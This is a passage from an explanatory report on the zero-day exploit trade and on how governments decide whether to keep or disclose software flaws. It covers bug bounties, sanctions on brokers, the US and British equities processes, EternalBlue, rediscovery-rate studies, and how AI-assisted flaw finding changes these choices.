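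A large reward would also bring in more flaws, as Google's 2024 increase seems to have done for its most sensitive systems. Users benefit as long as the vendor buys and fixes the extra flaws, but the vendor's expense is open-ended because it can't tell which flaws a broker would otherwise have bought and has to pay the same price for all of them. As Geer recognized, the plan works best if serious flaws are scarce enough for the vendor to buy most of them. If there are a great many, the vendor can keep paying without making it much harder for a spy agency to find another.

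The vendor's own staff could also be a problem. An engineer who knows the code well might earn more by leaving and selling flaws back to the company, or might tell a friend where to look. An engineer could even add a flaw deliberately. Williams did not work for a software vendor, but his case suggests that good pay is not enough to prevent insider abuse. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it.

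Vendors have so far compromised by raising rewards while keeping them below brokers' prices. In 2025, Apple raised its top reward for a complete exploit chain to $2 million, or 29% to 40% of Crowdfense's advertised price for an iPhone exploit. That may be enough to attract some people who would otherwise sell to brokers, because sellers rarely collect the full advertised price and brokers' customers also expect them to maintain the exploit and keep it secret. Matching brokers' prices for every product would be harder to justify, particularly as exploit buyers could turn to flaws in equipment from companies that pay little or nothing for bug reports.

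### Sanctions, export controls and the Pall Mall Process

On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The sanctions block any property the targets have under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* explains. They were the first sanctions under a US law against the theft of trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

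Williams's crime was stealing his employer's tools, so the same charge would not apply to researchers who sell exploits they developed themselves. Under the sanctions, however, an American who sells such an exploit to Operation Zero now risks punishment.

The sanctions will probably have less effect on the broker's other business. Operation Zero advertised that its customers were outside NATO, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek reported that, according to the State Department, Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around earlier US sanctions. A Russian broker can still buy from Russian researchers and sell to the Russian government.

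Export controls depend on sellers applying for permission. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 the members added systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software," along with technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that the wording could make it illegal to report a flaw to a foreign vendor without a license, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure. The controls can restrain a spyware company that has offices, employees and government contracts to lose. They do much less to stop someone like Williams, who used a false name and encrypted messages. China is not a member, and each member decides for itself which exports to license.

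Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. Governments, researchers and technology companies, including Google, take part. A code of practice for governments followed in 2025, but it is voluntary. The process aims to prevent irresponsible use rather than end the trade, and some participating governments are customers.

There is little sign so far that these measures have reduced the use of exploits. The United States imposed sanctions on the spyware maker Intellexa in 2024, yet Charrier and colleagues report that in late 2025 it had adapted its operations and was still supplying customers who paid well. Spyware companies' share of the zero-days that Google could attribute has grown over several years of tighter rules. The use of these companies' exploits might have grown faster without the rules, and Google may have become better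 at recognizing their work, so the figures don't show whether the rules had an effect.

Action against criminal markets seems to have moved the exploit trade more than shrunk it. According to Bi.Zone, exploit sales fell from 18% of adverts on criminal forums in 2025 to 13% in 2026, after the authorities and others blocked several large forums. Prices stayed about the same, and the firm concluded that sellers had moved to private channels, where outsiders have more trouble finding them.

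## How governments decide to keep or disclose a flaw

Governments buy many of the exploits sold in secret, and their own agencies find flaws too. A government that learns of a flaw can tell the vendor and lose a way of spying, or keep the flaw secret and leave its own citizens exposed. This tradeoff was less of a problem in the Cold War. In a Columbia University study of US policy, Healey (2016) points out that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company at risk. Today spies, soldiers, hospitals and banks in rival countries often run the same software.

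### The case for each choice

A secret flaw can give an agency information it can't get any other way. Police and spies often can't break the encryption on a suspect's messages, so they have to read them on the phone itself. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) notes an argument that using flaws for this is safer than forcing companies to build in special access for the police, because the weaknesses already exist. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, wanted to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked," according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Flaws also have military uses. The cyberattack that crippled much of Iran's uranium enrichment, which reports attributed to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days.

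Disclosure may also do less good than it seems. The security researchers Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued there was no clear evidence that Russia and China were using the same zero-days as American agencies. If they aren't, the United States gives up a tool when it discloses a flaw, without taking anything away from its rivals.

The case for disclosure is that an agency may need a flaw against only a few dozen targets, while millions of people in its own country run the faulty software. A patch protects them from anyone who would exploit the flaw, including criminals. Others may find the same flaw, since, as former NSA deputy director Chris Inglis told Healey, "we are not the smartest guys on the planet." Someone can also steal such a flaw from those who keep it secret, as Peter Williams did from Trenchant. Even a small chance of discovery or theft can outweigh valuable intelligence if hospitals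 and power companies depend on the flawed software.

Whether to keep or disclose a flaw depends on who uses the product. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. Some exploited flaws in firewalls made by TopSec, a Chinese company with few if any American customers, and Healey thinks the NSA had good reason to keep those flaws. Others exploited flaws in Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, which protect companies across the United States. Healey thinks the NSA almost certainly should have disclosed those.

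### How the US process works

The United States has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2010, but agencies largely ignored it at first. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only internally. The White House took charge in 2014. That April, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had been exploiting the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The government denied this and revealed that it had a process favoring disclosure.

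The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current rules. It favors disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Agencies must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, including those found by their contractors, and recommend whether to keep it.

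| What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies | One business day |
| Agencies say whether keeping or disclosing the flaw would affect their work | Five business days |
| If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor | Seven business days |
| If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders | Every year |
| If criminals or a foreign government are found exploiting a kept flaw, the board decides again | One business day |

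The Equities Review Board has members from the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Justice Department's include the FBI. The board has no members from companies or consumer groups. Healey counts the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies as users of flaws, and Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security as defenders. Homeland Security has divided interests because it also contains law enforcement agencies.

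Daniel published nine questions for the board in 2014, and the charter expands on them. Some concern the danger to the public: how widely Americans use the product, how much harm an adversary could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, whether the government would notice if they did, and whether a patch is possible. Others concern how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether there is another way to get it. Under the charter, the board also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

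The government has not explained how the board weighs the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many flaws, because it can't tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code. A board that has less information than the vendor will find this even harder.

If the agencies can't agree, the board votes. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through National Security Council committees and ultimately to the president. The board can also compromise by restricting how agencies use a flaw or by warning only selected organizations.

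### Flaws that the board does not review

An agency that buys a flaw under a secrecy agreement doesn't have to put it through the review. The same applies to flaws that a foreign government shares under a similar agreement. The agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded.

This is a large gap, because sellers often want secrecy. Zetter explains that a seller who hopes to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on it. The exemption is reasonable in one respect: if the government could disclose whatever it bought, some sellers would stop dealing with it, and someone else would keep the flaws secret. But the exemption also gives an agency that expects to lose a vote a reason to buy the flaw under a secrecy agreement.

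In 2016 the FBI avoided the review by buying only the use of a tool, for a reported six-figure sum, to unlock the iPhone 5C of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The contract barred the FBI from learning how the tool worked, and officials concluded that a review would be pointless because they didn't know what the flaw was. FBI Director James Comey said the bureau chose this arrangement to save money. Inglis thought the flaw should have gone to the board.

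The original policy also exempted flaws that agencies already knew about in 2010, and it probably did not cover products that Americans and their allies don't use.

### Counting what the government keeps

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had already fixed some of the other 9%, and the agency was keeping the rest secret. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) presents the figure as covering one year, but Healey quotes an NSA statement that applies it to the agency's whole history.

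Schneier objects in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the remaining 9% could be one flaw, ten or a thousand. Every flaw also counts equally toward the percentage, though most matter very little. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, said in October 2026 that most "can be safely ignored," according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. An agency might find 91 minor flaws, each with an expected cost to the public of $100,000, and nine serious ones, each with an expected cost of $10 million. If it disclosed only the minor ones, it would disclose 91% of the flaws but remove only about 9% of the expected harm.

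When an agency discloses a flaw matters as much as whether it does. The Japan Times' *NSA says usually discloses software vulnerabilities* (2015) cites current and former officials who said that the NSA often used flaws for its own attacks before disclosing them. A flaw that an agency exploits for three years before reporting it still counts as disclosed, even though users were exposed throughout that time.

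Healey estimated how many flaws the US government keeps secret each year. In one year, probably 2015, the White House reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two. From this and other evidence, Healey concluded with high confidence that the government had kept fewer than ten a year since 2014. For earlier years, Healey started from a leaked NSA budget of $25.1 million for buying flaws, enough for 250 flaws at $100,000 each or about 50 at more realistic prices. Healey assumed that the NSA disclosed 91% of the flaws it bought in commercial products, then tripled the remainder to account for flaws bought by other agencies or found by government staff. This gave an estimate of 15 to 75 flaws kept each year.

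The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that the NSA discloses nine out of ten flaws it buys. An agency that pays $100,000 for a secret flaw presumably wants to use it, so it is unlikely to disclose that many. If the NSA kept most of its purchases, the real number before 2014 could have been several times higher.

Healey put the total stock in 2016 in the dozens, with moderate confidence. That estimate depends heavily on how long secret flaws last, and Healey assumed that half of the unused ones become useless within a year. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study of one collection of secret flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more. A government that kept 30 flaws a year from 2001 to 2013 and five a year from 2014 to 2016 would have about 12 left at the end if half of its stock became useless each year, but nearly 130 if flaws lasted seven years on average.

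Congress has since required an official count. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives a count of 39 flaws disclosed through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had chosen to keep the other ten in at least one earlier year. By early 2025 this was the only count the office had made public, although Zetter reports that it was required to provide counts going back to 2018.

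The document doesn't give the number of flaws kept. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new flaws the board considered, it kept about three, but if they were half, it kept 29. The 29 disclosures are far fewer than the roughly 98 implied by the 2015 figures, so agencies may have submitted fewer flaws, or the board may have kept a larger share. The release of ten older flaws in one year is consistent with a shrinking stock, but also with one much larger than Healey estimated. The office doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

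### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a kept flaw going wrong is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without a password or a click from the user. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former staff told the newspaper that it produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

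The Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

On May 12, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It moved between computers on its own and reached about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins limited the damage by finding an internet address in the code that worked as an off switch. In June a second program, NotPetya, used the same exploit to destroy data in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. WannaCry was later attributed to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. Gaudion puts the losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. The US government has never officially acknowledged making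 or using EternalBlue.

Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of this harm. Users had less than nine weeks to install the patch before WannaCry, and many did not install it in time. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had about five years, and many would have replaced their computers with ones that never had the flaw. The case is less clear for NotPetya, which also spread using stolen passwords and so could infect patched computers.

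Part of the NSA's mistake was failing to keep its exploit secure. Criminals could have studied Microsoft's patch and attacked people who were slow to install it, but the leak saved them that work by giving them a reliable exploit. An agency that keeps a flaw therefore has to consider the chance of a theft as well as the chance that someone else will find the flaw. It also needs to warn the vendor as soon as it suspects a theft. The government has not said whether the interagency board ever reviewed this flaw.

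### Britain's process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its equities process in November 2018. Like the American charter, it starts from the position that disclosure is usually in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies first considers each flaw. If they can't agree, the case goes to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the public and companies defend themselves. The hardest decisions can go to the head of GCHQ and the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

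The United States and Britain differ mainly in where the defenders work. In the United States, they come from separate departments with their own heads and budgets, but they share the vote with agencies that use flaws. In Britain, a defender often chairs the board but works for the agency that wants the intelligence. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, also examines how the British process works, an outside check that the United States lacks.

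Most other countries have not published anything comparable. US intelligence officials told Congress in early 2017 that more than 30 countries were developing ways to attack computers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that many were probably keeping zero-days without any process for weighing the risks.

### Who benefits and who pays

An agency that keeps a flaw gets the credit for what it learns, while outsiders suffer most of the harm if an attacker gets hold of it. The same problem makes vendors slow to patch. In a simple model, an agency that considers only its own interests keeps a flaw if:

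G > λ × p × L

G is the value of the intelligence, p is the chance that someone else will find or steal the flaw and use it, and L is the damage they would do. λ is the share of that damage that the agency bears, through attacks on its own systems or blame from Congress. The country as a whole bears all of the damage, so its λ is 1.

If keeping a flaw secret yields intelligence worth $20 million but carries a 5% chance of a $4 billion attack, the expected damage is $200 million and the government should disclose the flaw. But an agency that bears 2% of the damage expects to lose only $4 million, so it keeps the flaw secret. It would disclose only if it bore more than 10% of the damage.

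Individual officials also have an incentive to keep flaws, because they can point to the intelligence reports a flaw produced but not to an attack that disclosure prevented. If a kept flaw causes harm years later, secrecy may prevent outsiders from learning who decided to keep it.

Schneier (2015), in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, argues that moving the defenders into a separate agency would not be enough, because the spying agency would still learn about many flaws first and would not hand them over as long as the government valued surveillance above security.

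Agencies have some reasons to disclose. The NSA also protects government networks, which run much of the same commercial software, and its hackers have wanted to report some flaws because they were so dangerous. The interagency board is supposed to raise λ by giving a vote to departments that care about banks and power stations. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public doesn't know how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the ones that defend against them, so it is hard to judge whether the board has this effect.

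The process is also easy to change, because Congress has made only the reporting requirements law and a president can rewrite the rest. Healey told Zetter that the Trump administration could reverse the presumption, so that agencies keep flaws unless there is a reason to disclose them. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes preventing this by writing a presumption of disclosure into law. Gaudion prefers audits by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who could examine secret decisions that Congress and the courts rarely see. An audit could check the board's past predictions, for example by comparing its estimates of p with how often kept flaws turned up in attacks.

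### Healey and Daniel's call for a new process

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the government has to move beyond its current process for deciding which flaws to keep for attack, because AI is about to produce so many of them. Healey and Daniel were two of the process's best-known defenders. Daniel had chaired the board, and Healey had called the process "excellent" in 2016.

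Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that participants in Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to a specialized Anthropic model, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. If US agencies found 1% as many over the same period, the board would receive about 15 every working day, compared with the roughly 100 it reviewed in all of 2015. Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, but it doesn't have to debate whether to keep each flaw secret because its job is to get them fixed.

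A yearly review is also too slow if others are finding the same flaws. The Decoder describes a flaw in an online store that 11 people reported within six weeks. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else will find a kept flaw, the chance that this happens before the board reviews it again is 72%.

AI could also bring an agency's interests closer to the public's. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a shift from scarce zero-days to abundant ones, in which anyone who can use AI well gains access to flaws that governments used to hoard. An agency that can easily find a replacement loses less by disclosing a flaw. In the earlier example, suppose G falls from $20 million to $5 million and p rises from 5% to 25%. The agency's own expected loss is now $20 million, which is more than G, so it would disclose the flaw even though it still bears only 2% of the damage.

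But abundance also weakens the case for disclosure, because fixing one flaw achieves little if there are thousands more. Geer made the same point about buying flaws. An agency might also use short-lived flaws immediately. The charter gives agencies five business days just to comment on a new flaw, and an AI system could find a flaw and break into many targets in that time. A reformed process would need rules about using flaws while a decision is pending.

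Healey and Daniel's article seems to have drawn no published reply, but others want the government to do more hacking, which would increase its demand for flaws. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) treats zero-days as a strategic resource in the rivalry with China and asks whether the United States can acquire enough of them. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum allowed approved private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations. The existing process covers flaws that government contractors find, but *Policy Pulse* notes that the memorandum doesn't mention vulnerability disclosure.

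## How often others find a flaw that is being kept secret

The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on rediscovery, which means someone else finding the same flaw independently. EternalBlue got out because somebody stole it, but even perfect security at the NSA would not have stopped an outsider from finding the same mistake in Windows. If r is the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any one year, and it stays the same from year to year, then:

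Chance of rediscovery within t years = 1 − (1 − r)^t

The table applies this to three rates taken from, or close to, those in the two main studies. The last two columns give the number of flaws in a stock of 50 that others would be expected to find.

| Yearly rate (r) | One flaw, within three years | 50 flaws, first year | 50 flaws, within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 3 | 8 |
| 12.7% | 33% | 6 | 17 |
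| 20% | 49% | 10 | 24 |

A government holding 50 secret flaws should expect others to find some of them every year. Even if each flaw has only a 5.7% chance of being found within a year, the chance that others find at least one of the 50 is about 95%, assuming the finds are independent.

### Two ways to measure rediscovery

The 5.7% figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of 207 exploits that an anonymous research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Ablon and Bogart looked for signs that the flaws behind each exploit had become public. They found that about 40% of the exploits relied on flaws that were now public, mostly because a vendor had issued a security patch, and 38% on flaws that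 were still secret. Much of the remainder was uncertain, but in 21 cases programmers had removed a flaw while rewriting code, apparently without anyone recognizing it as a security problem.

To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart divided the period into one-year windows and calculated the share of the stock that became public in each. They removed those flaws from the stock before starting the next window. The median share was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows.

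*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders publish a flaw it depends on, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average relies on a statistical model that assumes a constant rate of discovery.

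These two results do not agree well. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that others find about 13.5% of the flaws each year, more than twice the reported 5.76%. One likely reason is that 5.76% is a median, so it does not show how high the rate was in the worst years. Another is that the estimate of average life left out flaws of uncertain status, flaws that programmers had removed by accident, and flaws in products that vendors no longer maintained. Few of those had become public, so leaving them out raises the implied rate. The 5.76% figure describes a typical year for this group's stock, but it is probably too low to use in the formula over several years.

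Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to a vendor before the patch came out. Their data cover flaws of high or critical severity, plus medium-severity ones in OpenSSL.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
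| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

People still quote higher figures from the first version of the paper. Naked Security summarized that version as covering more than 4,300 flaws, with 15% to 20% rediscovered within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier explained that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. The team then checked the Chrome records by hand. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's flaws others would find, because nobody outside the government knows what those flaws are like.

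The 12.7% counts only second reports made before the vendor released a patch, so it is not really a yearly rate. Within a month, 6.9% of the Chrome flaws had a second report from someone else. At that rate, 58% would have had one within a year, but the recorded figure was 10.2%. The rate may have fallen because the easiest flaws attracted a second report almost at once, or because nobody had a reason to report a flaw after the patch. A flaw that a government keeps secret gets no such patch, so others may be more likely to find it eventually than the Chrome figure suggests.

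### Which way the errors point

Herr and colleagues' figure may overstate how often others find the flaws that governments keep secret. Their data cover flaws that people had reported to vendors, including many that are fairly easy to find, whereas the RAND data cover only flaws that professionals had turned into working exploits. In figures that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, more than one person found 16.9% of the flaws in the most severe category, compared with 28.1% in the next, which suggests that the rate depends on the kind of flaw. Some of the repeat finds may also not be independent, since news of one flaw can lead other people to search the same part of a program.

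Vendors' records miss some rediscoveries. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. The records also leave out discoveries by attackers, who don't report the flaws they find.

The RAND figures have the same gap. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that they measure how often a flaw becomes public, while critics of stockpiling worry most about rival agencies finding it in secret. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap between two such agencies could be higher, because they look for similar flaws with similar methods, or lower, because an agency that has a few ways into a product may stop looking for more. The group that supplied the data also withheld 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. If those were still secret,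 the true rate is a little lower than the RAND figures.

One small piece of evidence comes from a real government stockpile, the NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already used one in attacks, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a 20% rate, because five flaws are a small sample and may not be typical.

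For the years before AI tools became common, a rate slightly above 10% fits both studies better than 5.7% does. The rate would still vary a lot between flaws, and Ablon and Bogart could not tell in advance which flaws would last. They found no statistically significant difference by type of flaw, platform or whether the source code was public, but their sample was small.

They did notice a difference between exploits the group had developed itself and the nine it had bought from outsiders. Seven of the nine became public, after an average of only 17 months. Nine exploits are too few to prove much, but if the pattern holds, the American equities process's exemption for flaws bought under secrecy agreements covers the flaws that others are most likely to find.

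### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Reporting a flaw achieves less if many others remain. Suppose a rival finds 20 flaws a year in a product. If the product has 1,000 equally obvious flaws, the rival has a 2% chance of finding any particular one that year, and a defender would have to fix about 500 to halve the rival's finds. If it has only 40, the chance is 50% and the defender would have to fix only about 20. So when the rediscovery rate is low, keeping a flaw secret can be fairly safe, but fixing it may also achieve little.

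Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that looking for flaws and patching them did much lasting good. As Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) explain in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Rescorla reasoned that software contains so many flaws that two people are very unlikely to find the same one. This argument challenges bug bounties as much as it does rules on stockpiling.

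Andy Ozment replied to Rescorla with data from Microsoft's security bulletins. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of its flaws, which is more than one would expect from Rescorla's argument. The true rate of independent discovery could be lower, because some of those finders may have worked together, or higher, because other people may have found a flaw too late to get credit.

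In 2006 Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. According to Ablon and Bogart, the study put the density of reported flaws at between zero and 0.033 per 1,000 lines of code, or at most one in about 30,000 lines. Common estimates for bugs of every kind are 3 to 20 per 1,000 lines before a thorough review. OpenBSD's flaws look sparse by comparison, but the figure counts only reported flaws, and much less carefully written software could have a very different density.

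Rediscovery rates alone can't settle the question, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel simulated the search for flaws and got a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature software but less than 1% for mature software. Mature software may have fewer flaws left, but the remaining ones are harder to find. As Ablon and Bogart note, a low rate could mean that flaws are plentiful, that they are well hidden, or both.

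Flaws also tend to occur in clusters. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the program and often find more. One report can therefore lead to several fixes, even in a product with many flaws. An agency that reports one flaw may also lose a nearby one that it wanted to keep, which gives it another reason not to report the first.

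### Two states that run the same software

A state's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Moore and colleagues studied this with a game between two states that use the same software. One state finds a flaw first, by chance. It can defend by reporting the flaw so that the vendor protects everyone, or it can stockpile the flaw. If it stockpiles, the other state may rediscover the flaw and face the same choice. A state that finds a flaw does not know whether its rival already has it.

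| Outcome | First finder's payoff | Other state's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Either state reports the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first finder has the flaw and keeps it | 1 − δ | −1 − δ |
| Both states have the flaw and keep it | −δ | −δ |

The advantage of being the only state with the flaw is 1. The harm that criminals and others do in each country while the flaw remains unpatched is δ, which lies between 0 and 1.

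Suppose the states are equally skilled and State B always stockpiles. If State A stockpiles too, each is equally likely to end up as the only holder, so those gains and losses cancel out and A can expect −δ. If A instead reports whatever it finds, it loses only when B finds the flaw first and A does not rediscover it. Its expected payoff is then −½(1 − r)(1 + δ), where r is the chance of rediscovery over the whole time the flaw is useful. Comparing the two, A does better to stockpile if:

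δ < (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Frequent rediscovery makes stockpiling less attractive because a state is less likely to be the only one with the flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is 16% (the three-year figure for a yearly rate of 5.7%), both states stockpile unless δ is above 0.72. The threshold falls to 0.34 if the chance is 49%, and to 0.05 if it is 90%.

But rediscovery leads both states to defend only if δ equals 1 or rediscovery is certain. If A knows that B will report everything it finds, A can stockpile safely, because at worst B also finds the flaw and gets it fixed for everyone. Above the threshold, one state reports and the other still stockpiles. When the states differ in skill, the weaker one is more likely to report.

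In a second version of the game, the states use the flaws they know about to attack. If both have the same flaw, whoever strikes first gains 1 and the other loses 1. Two evenly matched states both attack, and a state that expects to be quicker than its rival attacks regardless of the rival's skill. More frequent rediscovery again narrows the range of cases in which both attack, and both defending is again never a stable outcome.

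Moore and colleagues thought this could explain why there had been few if any reported attacks on power grid and refinery control systems, whose flaws both sides can easily find. The explanation fit poorly even then, because the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment, which targeted such a system, became public the same year. The game also assumes that patches arrive instantly and that both sides depend equally on the software. Dependence is unequal in Healey's example of the Chinese TopSec firewalls, and in such cases a state has little reason to report a flaw, whatever the value of r.

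### What happens when everyone searches with AI

AI lets many more people look for flaws. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 63%. But people who run the same few models on the same code are not searching independently. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* says that researchers, defenders and attackers who use the same public model are "drawing from one shared brain." If the model finds a flaw for one of them, it will probably find it for the others.

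The flaw in the online store, two of the nginx2root flaws and apparently the libxslt flaw, all mentioned earlier, had more than one finder in 2026. One person who triages reports described waves of duplicates arriving within days of a first find, with the same cause and slightly different wording.

None of this gives a reliable value for r, because people write about striking coincidences and not about flaws that only one person found. It also isn't clear that everyone in these cases used AI, and near-simultaneous finds happened before AI tools existed, as with Heartbleed. No study like RAND's appears to have followed secret flaws through the period when these tools became common.

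Vlcek argues that AI has made easy-to-find flaws worthless to anyone who wants to be the only one who knows about them, while hard-to-find flaws have stayed rare and become more valuable. When Vlcek's company, AISLE, tested different AI systems on the same code, the flaws they found overlapped very little. If this result holds more generally, a state with its own private tools could still find many flaws that others miss. The result needs independent confirmation, because AISLE sells an AI system for finding flaws and Vlcek gives no figures for the overlap.

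Vlcek also points to the highest prices that brokers offer for exploits, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. This is weaker evidence, because phones have become harder to break into and an exploit chain now needs more parts. Still, Pesoli and colleagues similarly note that earlier automated tools made some kinds of flaw much cheaper to find, but that high-end exploits remained expensive because turning an input that crashes a program into a reliable attack still takes a lot of work.

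If both claims are right, a single value of r is misleading. Suppose that public AI models can find 20 of the flaws in a stock of 50, so each of those has a 90% chance of being rediscovered within a year, while the other 30 keep the old rate of 5.7%. Others would find about 20 flaws in the first year, or 39% of the stock. If we applied that rate for three years, we would expect them to find 39 flaws, but they would actually find about 25, because nearly all the easy ones would be found in the first year, leaving mostly hard ones.

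A flaw that is hard to find may not stay secret, since a new model may find what the previous one missed. The risk of discovery would then jump with each major release instead of rising steadily. An agency could monitor this risk by running every new public model on the software whose flaws it is keeping secret. If the model finds one of those flaws without a hint, the agency should assume that other people will too. A failed search would be weaker evidence that the flaw is still safe to keep, because someone else may use a better method or spend more on the search.

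A rare flaw can also lose its value if it is part of an exploit chain with common ones. If a chain needs five flaws and each has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year, the chance that others find at least one of them in that time is 25%. If each flaw's chance is 20%, the chance that others find at least one rises to 67%.

The public harm from rediscovery depends on who finds the flaw. An honest finder reports it and ends the danger, while an attacker uses it. Suppose honest finders discover a flaw an average of 0.15 times a year and attackers 0.05 times. An attacker has a 25% chance of finding it first, and can then use it for nearly seven years on average before an honest finder reports it. If AI makes both groups ten times faster, the attacker's chance stays at 25%, but the average time before a report falls to eight months. AI could therefore make rediscovery much more common and still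 reduce the harm from some secret flaws. Faster reporting would help little against an attacker who can break into thousands of computers in the first few days.

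## Laws and programs that send flaws to governments

Reporting a flaw ends the danger only if the report reaches someone who will fix it. China and the European Union now require companies to tell government bodies about some flaws before a patch exists, and the United States invites them to. Governments can use these reports to warn people at risk and press vendors to act. But many of the same governments employ hackers, who could learn of unpatched flaws from the reports instead of finding or buying them.

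### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, describes the same rules' limits on researchers. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is, release code that shows how to exploit it, or share an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's vendor.

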